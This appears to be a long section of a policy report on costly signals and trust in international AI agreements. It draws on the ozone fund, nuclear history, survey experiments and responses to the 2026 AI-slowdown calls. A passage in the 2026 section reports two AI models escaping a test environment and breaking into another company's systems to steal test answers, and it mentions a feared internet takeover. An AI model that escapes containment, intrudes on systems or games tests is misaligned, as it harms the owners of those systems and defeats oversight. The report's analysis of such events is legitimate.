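Later papers differ on whether sharing technology is a favour. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats it as an incentive to sign a treaty, and notes that it may also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They base this partly on human rights and partly on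 the fact that inventors draw on knowledge built up by people all over the world. A government that agrees with them may regard American offers of access as meeting an overdue obligation, and give Washington little credit for them.

### What the ozone fund bought

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for paying countries to accept limits. China and India refused to sign at first. Rich countries had consumed 88 per cent of the ozone-damaging chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010). But China and India had 35 per cent of the world's people and fast-growing demand for refrigerators and other products that used CFCs. Both insisted that industrial countries pay the full extra cost of switching to substitutes.

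In June 1990 governments agreed in London to create a fund for this purpose. In a decision published by the UN Environment Programme, they promised to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries and required contributions to come on top of other aid. The Multilateral Fund began with a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, which governments could raise by up to $80 million as more countries joined.

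The offer seems to have worked. A year later China announced that it would join, and governments increased the fund to $200 million, according to a British minister quoted in Hansard (1991). Another 17 countries had joined between the London meeting and China's announcement, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. India joined in 1992.

China had demanded such a fund before one existed, so the money probably influenced its decision to join. But the protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Pfluger concludes that India, which was more reluctant, joined both to receive the aid and to avoid the trade restrictions.

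The fund on its own was weak evidence of what rich countries wanted, because the initial sum was small for them and their chemical companies hoped to sell the substitutes. But these countries were also cutting their own use of CFCs first, which was harder to explain as a way of holding poorer countries back.

India worried about becoming dependent on chemicals it could not make. The 1990 amendment therefore required rich countries to transfer the best available substitutes, but private companies owned much of the technology. One leading Indian business group found that foreign manufacturers would share their know-how only in return for majority stakes in Indian companies, according to India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money*. An American government that promised to share AI know-how would face the same obstacle, because companies hold most of that know-how.

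The money also came slowly. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) reported that India had expected about $2 billion but had received just over $10 million by June 1995. By 1997 the fund had approved about $24 million for India, while Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement* put the net cost of India's programme at around $1.6 billion.

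Governments did keep paying into the Multilateral Fund. From 1991 to 2025 they pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund paid out $3.90 billion (Multilateral Fund, *Pioneering environmental change*). In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion for the next three years, the largest budget so far (IISD, *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*). In November 2026, they approved another $695 million in Kigali (EcoPortal, *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares*, 2026). All the pledges up to 2025 add up to less than 1 per cent of what four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026.

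Recipients have unusual power over this arrangement because developing countries hold half the seats on the fund's executive committee. The 1990 amendment also recognised that these countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on the promised money and technology. A country that accepted a limit on AI training could ask for a stronger link, so that it would no longer have to obey the limit if the leading state cut off its access to the shared technology.

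But the right payment would be much harder to calculate for AI. Engineers could estimate the extra cost of making a refrigerator without CFCs, whereas nobody can say with much confidence what an AI industry would have been worth to a country that agreed not to build one. Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy the ozone bargain unless they offer similarly clear payments and a credible threat of sanctions.

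### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

Other proposals are modeled on the nuclear bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of four possible designs. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than the ozone fund because recipients could use some of the shared technology to make weapons.

President Dwight Eisenhower announced "Atoms for Peace" at the UN on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. Two days later, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, so the offer was less of a sacrifice than it sounded. A sceptic judging an offer of AI chips should likewise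 ask how much of the giver's lead would remain afterwards, since a country with a large enough stockpile can give some away without losing any advantage.

The United States later supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries. Under Article IV of the NPT, members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The IAEA runs technical projects for this purpose, but O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the global South think its help has fallen short.

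India showed how a recipient could turn peaceful nuclear aid to military use. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on condition that India use them for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier countries formed a group to tighten their export rules, which made some technology harder to buy even for countries that had kept their promises.

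In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was exceptional by analysing more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists increased the risk. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help.

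Nicholas Miller was more optimistic in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but they also attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

For AI, Fuhrmann's finding suggests that a sincere leader has reason to be careful even with training courses, if they teach people to build frontier models. Miller's suggests that continuing supply can restrain a recipient, which supports renting out computing power rather than handing over model weights. Weights are also riskier than a research reactor in that a dangerous model is ready to use as soon as someone has the chips to run it, whereas India had to extract plutonium from its reactor's fuel and design a weapon.

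### A duty that rich states barely kept

Promises to share technology can fail through neglect as well as misuse. Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires rich members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. The agreement, which took effect in 1995, sets no amount or deadline for these transfers, and rich countries report on their own performance.

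Suerie Moon, a scholar of global health policy, reviewed their reports for 1999 to 2007. She found that only about a fifth of the programmes they listed involved technology transfer aimed specifically at the least developed countries. Many of the others helped developing countries in general or did not transfer technology.

A leading AI state could sign up to a similar duty while giving up almost nothing, whatever its motives. The ozone fund was a firmer promise because it had a budget, rules about which costs it would cover, and recipients with a say in its decisions. An AI agreement could go further by stating how much computing power each recipient would get each year, and what would happen if they did not receive it.

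### American exports and Chinese open models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, models, security tools and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies could support them with loans and guarantees. The programme's stated aims were to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

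Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) had made the case for such a strategy two days earlier in *The Other AI Race*. They argued that exports would bring development benefits to the global South and earn money for American research. Customers would also find it expensive to switch suppliers, and the United States could, when necessary, restrict the computing power it rented out. In return, they wanted recipients to support American export controls, secure their data centres and remove Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems.

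Better data-centre security would make AI safer by making models harder to steal. The rest of the strategy would make just as much sense if AI posed no danger. The strategy places no requirements on American laboratories, so adopting it would not help a sceptic tell a safety motive from a wish for customers and influence.

The export controls of November 2026 push buyers further towards renting access instead of owning chips. Lu and Winter-Levy had recommended concentrating on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, but the new licence rules cover two of the five, Brazil and Indonesia. A Brazilian hospital can still use American AI, but Washington has more control over that access than it would if a Brazilian company owned the chips. Chatham House advises middle powers to spread their AI infrastructure across like-minded countries so that no single state controls every layer.

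American chip sales to China could have narrowed the United States' lead further. Under a rule issued in January 2026, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers, which might have meant 2 million chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. It estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China, a wider gap than the UN panel's ratio of five to one, which covers only the largest supercomputers.

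American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* opposes selling China either chips or chipmaking equipment, because both would help it catch up. The US administration pursued dominance differently. When it allowed sales of the weaker H20 chip in 2025, it hoped to keep China dependent on American technology, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. A government that feared dangerous AI more than lost influence would have been slow to sell a rival so much computing power for that purpose.

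Some Chinese companies share the models themselves, not just access to them. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of powerful models, which anyone can download, adapt and run for the cost of the computing power. Once someone has downloaded a model, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can take it back. Lu and Winter-Levy report that DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release in early 2025. Alibaba said that its Qwen3 models handled 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4.

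China's practice of giving models away addresses the fear of dependence better than the American programme does, although users still rely on China for new versions. It is much less useful as evidence of safety motives, because a company that trails the American leaders can win users and push down its rivals' prices by giving models away. Chinese cloud companies also compete on price, charging 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones in South-East Asia. A government mainly afraid of misuse would worry that nobody can recall the models once they are released.

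The training places that Xi promised developing countries are safer than open weights, but they cost China so little that it would have reason to offer them simply to win friends.

Washington and Beijing could both make their programmes more informative about their motives by giving up something they value for the sake of safety. Washington could give a regional body in Africa or Latin America a data centre that American officials could not shut down alone. It could equip that data centre, and American ones, with devices that detect dangerous training runs. Beijing could have an outside body test Chinese companies' most powerful models before the weights are published, and let that body block a release.

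### A deal that leaves China second

Sharing with poorer countries would not settle the rivalry between the United States and China. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will reject any agreement on the pace of AI development that keeps China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to encourage a mutual deal. In effect, Washington would hold back on that threat in exchange for both countries slowing down.

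Suppose, for illustration, that China assigns a value of 3 to continuing the race, because it might still overtake the United States, and a value of 2 to a slowdown that would leave it in second place. It would refuse the slowdown. It would accept if American pressure reduced the value of racing to 1, or if the United States shared technology or income worth 2, which would raise the value of the slowdown to 4.

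Sharing and threats could each produce an agreement, but only sharing could help convince China that Washington's motive was safety. A state seeking dominance would readily threaten its rival, and might hope the rival refused so that it could carry out the threat. Pressure can also backfire. Rhodium Group says the 2022 American export controls greatly accelerated China's drive for technological self-reliance, and a more self-reliant China would have less to fear from throttling. However, threats give away no technology, and a mutual slowdown would restrain American laboratories whether Washington obtained it through sharing or threats.

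The most direct answer to China's objection would be to let it catch up. Suppose the United States stopped adding computing power while China's grew by half each year. If China started with a fifth of the American total, it would draw level after

ln 5 / ln 1.5 ≈ 4 years

With the wider gap that AI Frontiers estimates, it would take about five and a half to six years. A protectionist government would almost certainly refuse, since it would be agreeing to lose its lead on a timetable. A sincere one might also refuse if it thought Chinese laboratories were careless. It could reduce that risk by making each year's growth depend on inspections in both countries and ending the American freeze if China failed them.

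## How rivals have read costly signals before

If the United States froze its computing power until China caught up, that would be a larger sacrifice than any government has offered over AI, but Chinese officials might still call it a trick. Signalling theory assumes that observers notice a sacrifice, work out which kinds of state would make it and revise their opinions accordingly. Political scientists have tested this assumption by asking members of the public about hypothetical crises and by reading what officials wrote about real rivals.

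### Doubters move least

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals most changed the minds of people who had needed the least reassurance to begin with, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. The paper attributes this to motivated scepticism, in which people accept evidence that fits their outlook and find reasons to dismiss evidence that does not.

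Opinions can also move apart when everyone reasons well. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one signal widened the gap between a more trusting government and a distrustful one from 25 percentage points to 42. A motivated sceptic also changes its view of what the signal means. If the distrustful government decided that protectionist states would make the same sacrifice just as often as sincere ones, no number of sacrifices would change its mind at all.

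In laboratory tests of Kydd's reassurance model, signals moved players in the direction he predicted, but the players cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Whether they could reassure each other depended heavily on how much trust they started with.

### Small sacrifices and large ones

In December 2017 Quek tested his four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost X bore for sending the threat and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". The respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

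| Kind of cost | Average rating, no cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost was no more convincing than no cost, except when X could recover it by keeping its word. This may be because a state that chooses a small sacrifice over a large one looks half-hearted. High costs raised the ratings compared with no cost, although the rise for instalment costs was small enough that it could be due to chance. Quek suggests that people discount future costs and may suspect that the sender will stop paying.

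If people read promises of restraint in the same way, symbolic limits on AI laboratories would persuade nobody. Inspections would also be a weak signal at first, because most of their cost comes later. A deposit in escrow would be a stronger signal.

However, the advantage of reducible costs is less clear than it looks. At zero cost the four descriptions mean the same thing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point difference came from wording alone, and it exceeds the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added. Reducible costs produced the steepest rise partly because they started lowest, and at the high level they did no better than tied hands. Quek tested threats, so he did not show that an escrow deposit would make a promise of restraint more believable.

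Listeners may ignore a costly signal even when senders use it as theory predicts. Quek had earlier run games in which some players had more reason than others to stand firm. Those players were more likely to pay for a costly signal, but their opponents were no more likely to give way after seeing one.

### A record of restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, studied promises more directly. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 American adults to imagine advising the president in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and promises peaceful relations afterwards. Half the respondents read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and the other half read that the United States was. Separately,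 half read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and the other half read that it had pressed Vietnam to reopen the deal.

Respondents rated how likely China was to go on challenging American forces even if it got the islands. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher numbers meant more faith in China's promise, a record of restraint raised the average from 1.72 to 2.06, while military superiority lowered it by 0.18. The effect of restraint was about the same for a strong China as for a weaker one. Restraint also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand, without making China's threat less believable.

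This is fairly good news for a leading AI state, which can build a record of keeping agreements but cannot easily make itself weak. But the effect was modest. On a scale whose midpoint was "as likely as not", five years of good behaviour moved the average American from slightly doubtful to almost exactly undecided. China's record explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers.

Power undermined China's promise through what *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a threat more believable also weaken the promise to spare a country that complies. If Washington tightened its hold on the chip supply to push China into a deal, for example, Beijing would have more reason to fear the next demand.

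Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, points out that the version of China with the bad record in that experiment had both broken its word and behaved more aggressively, so respondents might have been reacting to either. In May 2024 he separated the two in a survey of 1,515 American adults. Everyone read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up, and half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

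Learning of the broken commitment lowered people's belief in China's future promises by 0.40 on a four-point scale. Belief in promises from Japan, an American ally, fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share who thought they would believe China dropped by 18 percentage points, while the 5-point drop for Japan could have been due to chance.

A leading state that breaks a promise about AI should therefore expect its rivals to remember the breach more than its allies do. In theory this makes its promises to rivals more believable, because it has more to lose by breaking them. Takei notes that nobody has yet established whether listeners reason that way. He also found that the broken commitment made no clear difference to Americans' willingness to work with either government. People can distrust a state's promises and still want to deal with it, which supports the view that sceptical states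 might sign an AI agreement without being sure of the leader's motives.

Promises may also be more credible when leaders would suffer politically at home for breaking them, but the evidence is mixed. One experiment found that Americans disapproved of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. Takei and a colleague repeated it and did not get the same result. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* reports a survey of 1,404 Americans, who expected foreign leaders, dictators as much as elected ones, to suffer at home for failing to carry out a threat. Beijing may therefore be as able as Washington to bind itself through public commitments.

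### Whether the public can stand in for officials

None of these respondents had to advise a real government. Cebul and colleagues acknowledge that officials tend to be more patient and think further ahead, but argue that this makes their test harder to pass. Ordinary people are more likely to focus on the immediate threat, so if even they care about a rival's promises, officials probably do too.

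In a supplemental appendix, Cebul and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. China's record had about a 25% larger effect on this group's faith in its promise than on the full sample's, and about a 50% larger effect on their willingness to resist. These estimates are rough because the group is small, and middle-aged graduates are a poor proxy for national security advisers. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Quek cites, in which members of Israel's parliament responded to costly signals much as the Israeli public did.

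Real officials also know the countries involved, read intelligence and argue with colleagues before reaching a view. Most of the respondents in these experiments were Americans, and in the two studies of promises they judged China or Japan. Their answers don't show how officials in Beijing, New Delhi or Nairobi would judge an American sacrifice.

### What leaders and intelligence services noticed

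*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an article by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how British officials viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how American officials viewed the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials.

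Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. In the first, officials watch for costly acts, such as signing an arms control treaty or withdrawing from a foreign war. In the second, they watch whether the adversary's armed forces are growing or shrinking. In the third, which she proposed and called selective attention, leaders notice evidence that fits their existing beliefs and vivid evidence such as their impressions from meetings. Intelligence services, in this explanation, rely on what they know best, usually the number and quality of the adversary's weapons.

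The third explanation fitted the records best. Carter's advisers, for instance, saw the Soviet Union sign the SALT II treaty on nuclear arms in 1979 and intervene in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, treated the Soviet intervention in Ethiopia as proof of expansionist aims, but Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, did not. Carter changed his mind sharply only when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

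Vivid impressions can be badly wrong. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Impressions were more accurate in the Soviet case. In December 1984, Margaret Thatcher said that she could do business with Mikhail Gorbachev, who had not yet become Soviet leader or made any concessions.

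Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who judged the adversary correctly. All her cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives of dictatorships are too thin to study in this way. Chinese officials may weigh evidence differently.

If China's leaders and intelligence analysts judge American intentions by different evidence, an AI signal would have to convince both groups. The analysts would probably count American chips and data centres and measure the electricity they use. A cap on training runs that left all of these in place might not impress them much, even if it cost American companies a great deal. The leaders would be more likely to remember how an American president behaved at a summit. Removing chips from use in front of Chinese inspectors might impress both groups.

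### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had about nine of them. Its representative at the UN, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment for cheating. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

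Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb programme first. The United States would have kept its weapons until the later stages, and its scientists would still have known how to build more afterwards. An American government that only wanted to preserve its monopoly could therefore have made the same offer. Like Johnson's inspection offer of 1967, the plan put little of the American nuclear advantage at risk at the outset.

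Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. This was just as uninformative about Soviet motives, since Moscow had no bombs to destroy and, like Washington, was asking the other side to make the first sacrifice.

The United States did not help its case by continuing to make bombs and, on 1 July, exploding one over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In December the UN commission endorsed the main points of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Moscow never accepted the plan.

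A more generous plan might also have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he did not want foreigners inspecting Soviet industry. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949.

If an American president offered to cap domestic AI laboratories only after a worldwide inspection system was running, the offer would follow the same order as Baruch's plan. China would have to reveal its data centres while the United States continued to train larger models. Baruch had a reasonable motive for putting inspection first, since a country that disarms before it can check on others takes a risk, but Moscow could not tell from the plan that this was his motive.

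### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev's first large gesture, a unilateral halt to Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, had little effect in Washington. He extended the halt several times, but the Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could resume whenever it liked, as it did in February 1987.

Gorbachev's later concessions were harder to dismiss. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Reagan signed in December 1987, the two countries eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev also let American inspectors station themselves outside a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years. Soviet governments had treated inspection as a cover for spying since the Baruch Plan, so Western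 officials knew how much Moscow disliked accepting it.

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, whatever the West did. He would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and withdraw units trained to land assault troops and cross rivers under fire. An army planning to invade Western Europe would have needed all these forces, while one that only meant to defend itself could spare them more easily.

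The announcement astonished analysts of Soviet policy. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that month that anyone who had forecast such a cut a week earlier would have been called crazy. The speech was persuasive partly because analysts had not expected a hostile Soviet Union to make such a cut.

Western leaders changed their minds about Gorbachev at different times. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era, but his former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, remained suspicious. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new national security adviser, said that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western allies. President George H. W. Bush spent several months reviewing policy before he responded. Many of the remaining doubts faded only in late 1989, when Gorbachev let the communist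 governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

### What differed

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Gorbachev, 1985–1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | The other side would have had to | The Soviet Union did, over tests and troop cuts; the missile cuts were mutual but unequal |
| Whether the sender could undo its sacrifice | Easily, since it kept its bombs until late and its know-how for good | Tests could resume at once; missiles and divisions would take years to replace |
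| Repetition | One proposal, with little change | A series of concessions over more than four years |
| Other conduct | More bombs and a test at Bikini | Withdrawal from Afghanistan, release of dissidents, restraint in Eastern Europe |

All four conditions were worse in 1946, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most. Gorbachev's own record is more helpful. He moved first by halting nuclear tests, then extended the halt, yet he persuaded few people in Washington. He did not move first with the INF Treaty, which was a joint agreement, but he gave up more than the Americans did and could not easily get it back. Irreversible and unequal losses therefore seem more persuasive than going first. This is uncertain, because by 1987 Reagan had also met Gorbachev three times and seen other Soviet policies begin to change.

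An AI signal can be only partly irreversible. A government that pauses training for six months can start again the next day, just as Gorbachev could resume nuclear testing. If it destroys chips or hands them to a country it does not control, it will need time and money to replace them. But it cannot erase what its engineers know, just as Baruch could not have offered to erase American physicists' knowledge of how to build a bomb.

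### How far two cases can be trusted

The audiences differed as much as the signals did. In 1946 Stalin alone decided how the Soviet Union would respond, and he was already building a bomb. In the late 1980s Gorbachev was addressing many elected governments and their voters, some of whom were eager to believe him. He might not have persuaded someone like Stalin, however much he gave up.

Gorbachev also had reason to make military cuts because military spending was straining the Soviet economy. Even a hostile leader might have wanted a rest before resuming the contest. Yarhi-Milo observes that hawks often attribute a rival's concessions to economic or domestic needs. This is reasonable, because a sacrifice that relieves the sender of a burden is weaker evidence of goodwill. Gorbachev's restraint in Eastern Europe was stronger evidence, since he lost an empire that an expansionist would have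 fought to keep.

The Soviet Union was in decline under Gorbachev, whereas the United States in 2026 leads in AI and hopes to extend its lead. In this respect, the United States is closer to its position in 1946. Americans in the experiment by Cebul and colleagues trusted promises from a powerful China less than promises from a weaker one, and other countries may likewise demand more from a leading AI state than the West demanded from Gorbachev.

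Those who came to trust Gorbachev were trusting one leader, and he lost power in December 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. The INF Treaty remained in force for almost 28 more years, until the United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

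## How the signals of 2026 were read

Gorbachev made concessions for more than four years before most of his doubters believed him. Offers of restraint in AI are much newer. Between July and December 2026, employees and heads of American AI companies called for slower development, and the US government declined to require it but agreed with China to hold talks on AI safety. Chinese officials and commentators replied publicly to some of these steps, so their replies can be compared with what each step required its sender to give up.

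### The July letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention China or chips.

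Shortly before the open letter from AI lab employees appeared, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. The letter's signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By the first evening, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google, according to rough figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

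Employees risked little by signing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz praised the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. The broad wording attracted signatures but made the statement weaker evidence of motive, since people could sign because they feared a catastrophe or because they wanted a government-backed truce in an expensive race. The employees also had no power to commit their companies, let alone the US government.

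### Amodei's essay

On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought one or two extra years of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

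His plan had three steps:

- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts such agreements.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they complied.

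Amodei also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He thought any slowdown by democracies should stop short of losing the American lead.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed him the same day, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported him. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

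### Official replies and press opinion

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo said AI mattered to the wellbeing of all humanity, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance. In the remarks quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he criticised the talk of rivalry but did not say whether AI should slow down.

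The commerce ministry was harsher, saying the essay confirmed that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid. Stan observed that the ministry was treating a company head's blog post as White House policy.

The Global Times also gave its own opinion, which is not the same as the government's position. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing Chinese AI and excluding China from global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The Decoder, a Western technology site, had also used the phrase "Cold War playbook" in its headline *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, which was about another of Amodei's essays.

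Four days after the editorial, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) applied a version of the costly-signal test, arguing that a company that truly wanted to slow down would behave differently. It listed Anthropic's recent purchases of computing power, including a $35 billion deal with one supplier and commitments of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. It also noted that the essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

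The chip purchases are weaker evidence than the newspaper suggested, because a company also needs chips to serve existing customers. Amodei had also said pacing did not mean halting training. But the basic complaint was fair in September, because Anthropic had asked the whole industry to slow down and had not yet slowed its own work.

In a more detailed freelance critique, *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下"鸿门宴"*, the Chinese commentator Li Yuhua (2026) compared the slowdown plan to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li argued that a joint slowdown would require model tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification, and that American standards for all of these might become the international template and limit China's room to catch up. If China refused to join, Li wrote, Washington could accuse it of neglecting global safety.

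Li also looked for a selfish motive behind each company's support. Anthropic would profit if its safety expertise became the industry standard, and xAI would gain time to catch up. Sam Altman said on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because of its safety work. Giving up a large sale of shares looks like a costly signal, but Li replied that the delay also spared OpenAI from explaining its losses to public investors, so it might have been a relief.

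Americans voiced similar suspicions. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would protect them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. Hostility towards a foreign rival can make people dismiss costly signals, but because Americans were suspicious too, it explains only part of the Chinese reaction.

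### Why the package looked protectionist

A sceptic has good reason to discount an offer to slow down that comes with a demand that only the rival lose chips. In the earlier example, the leading state would lose an advantage worth 40 by capping its own laboratories and gain cooperation worth 30, so a protectionist would refuse the cap. If the leader also tightened chip controls, and this widened its lead by 20, its net loss before counting cooperation would fall to 20. A protectionist would then gain 10 from the package, provided the cooperation still came.

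China probably would not cooperate, because it would have to accept both slower development and fewer chips. Without that cooperation, the package would leave the protectionist 20 worse off, while the chip controls alone would leave it 20 better off. A protectionist would therefore prefer to adopt the chip controls without the cap.

The US export rule that took effect on 19 November restricted remote access to American chips, as Amodei had asked, but no federal rule made American laboratories slow down. Officials may have had their own reasons for the export rule, and there is no evidence that they took it from his essay. Seen from Beijing, though, only the part of his plan aimed at China had become binding.

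Amodei had a safety reason for wanting both. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. A rival with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time for safety research. A sincere safety motive and a protectionist one would both explain the package, so a sceptic cannot infer the motive from it.

Anthropic's earlier writing made the protectionist reading easier. In its May policy paper, Anthropic described America's task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". Amodei kept his position after the replies from Beijing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), he again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

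### A slowdown without the chip demand

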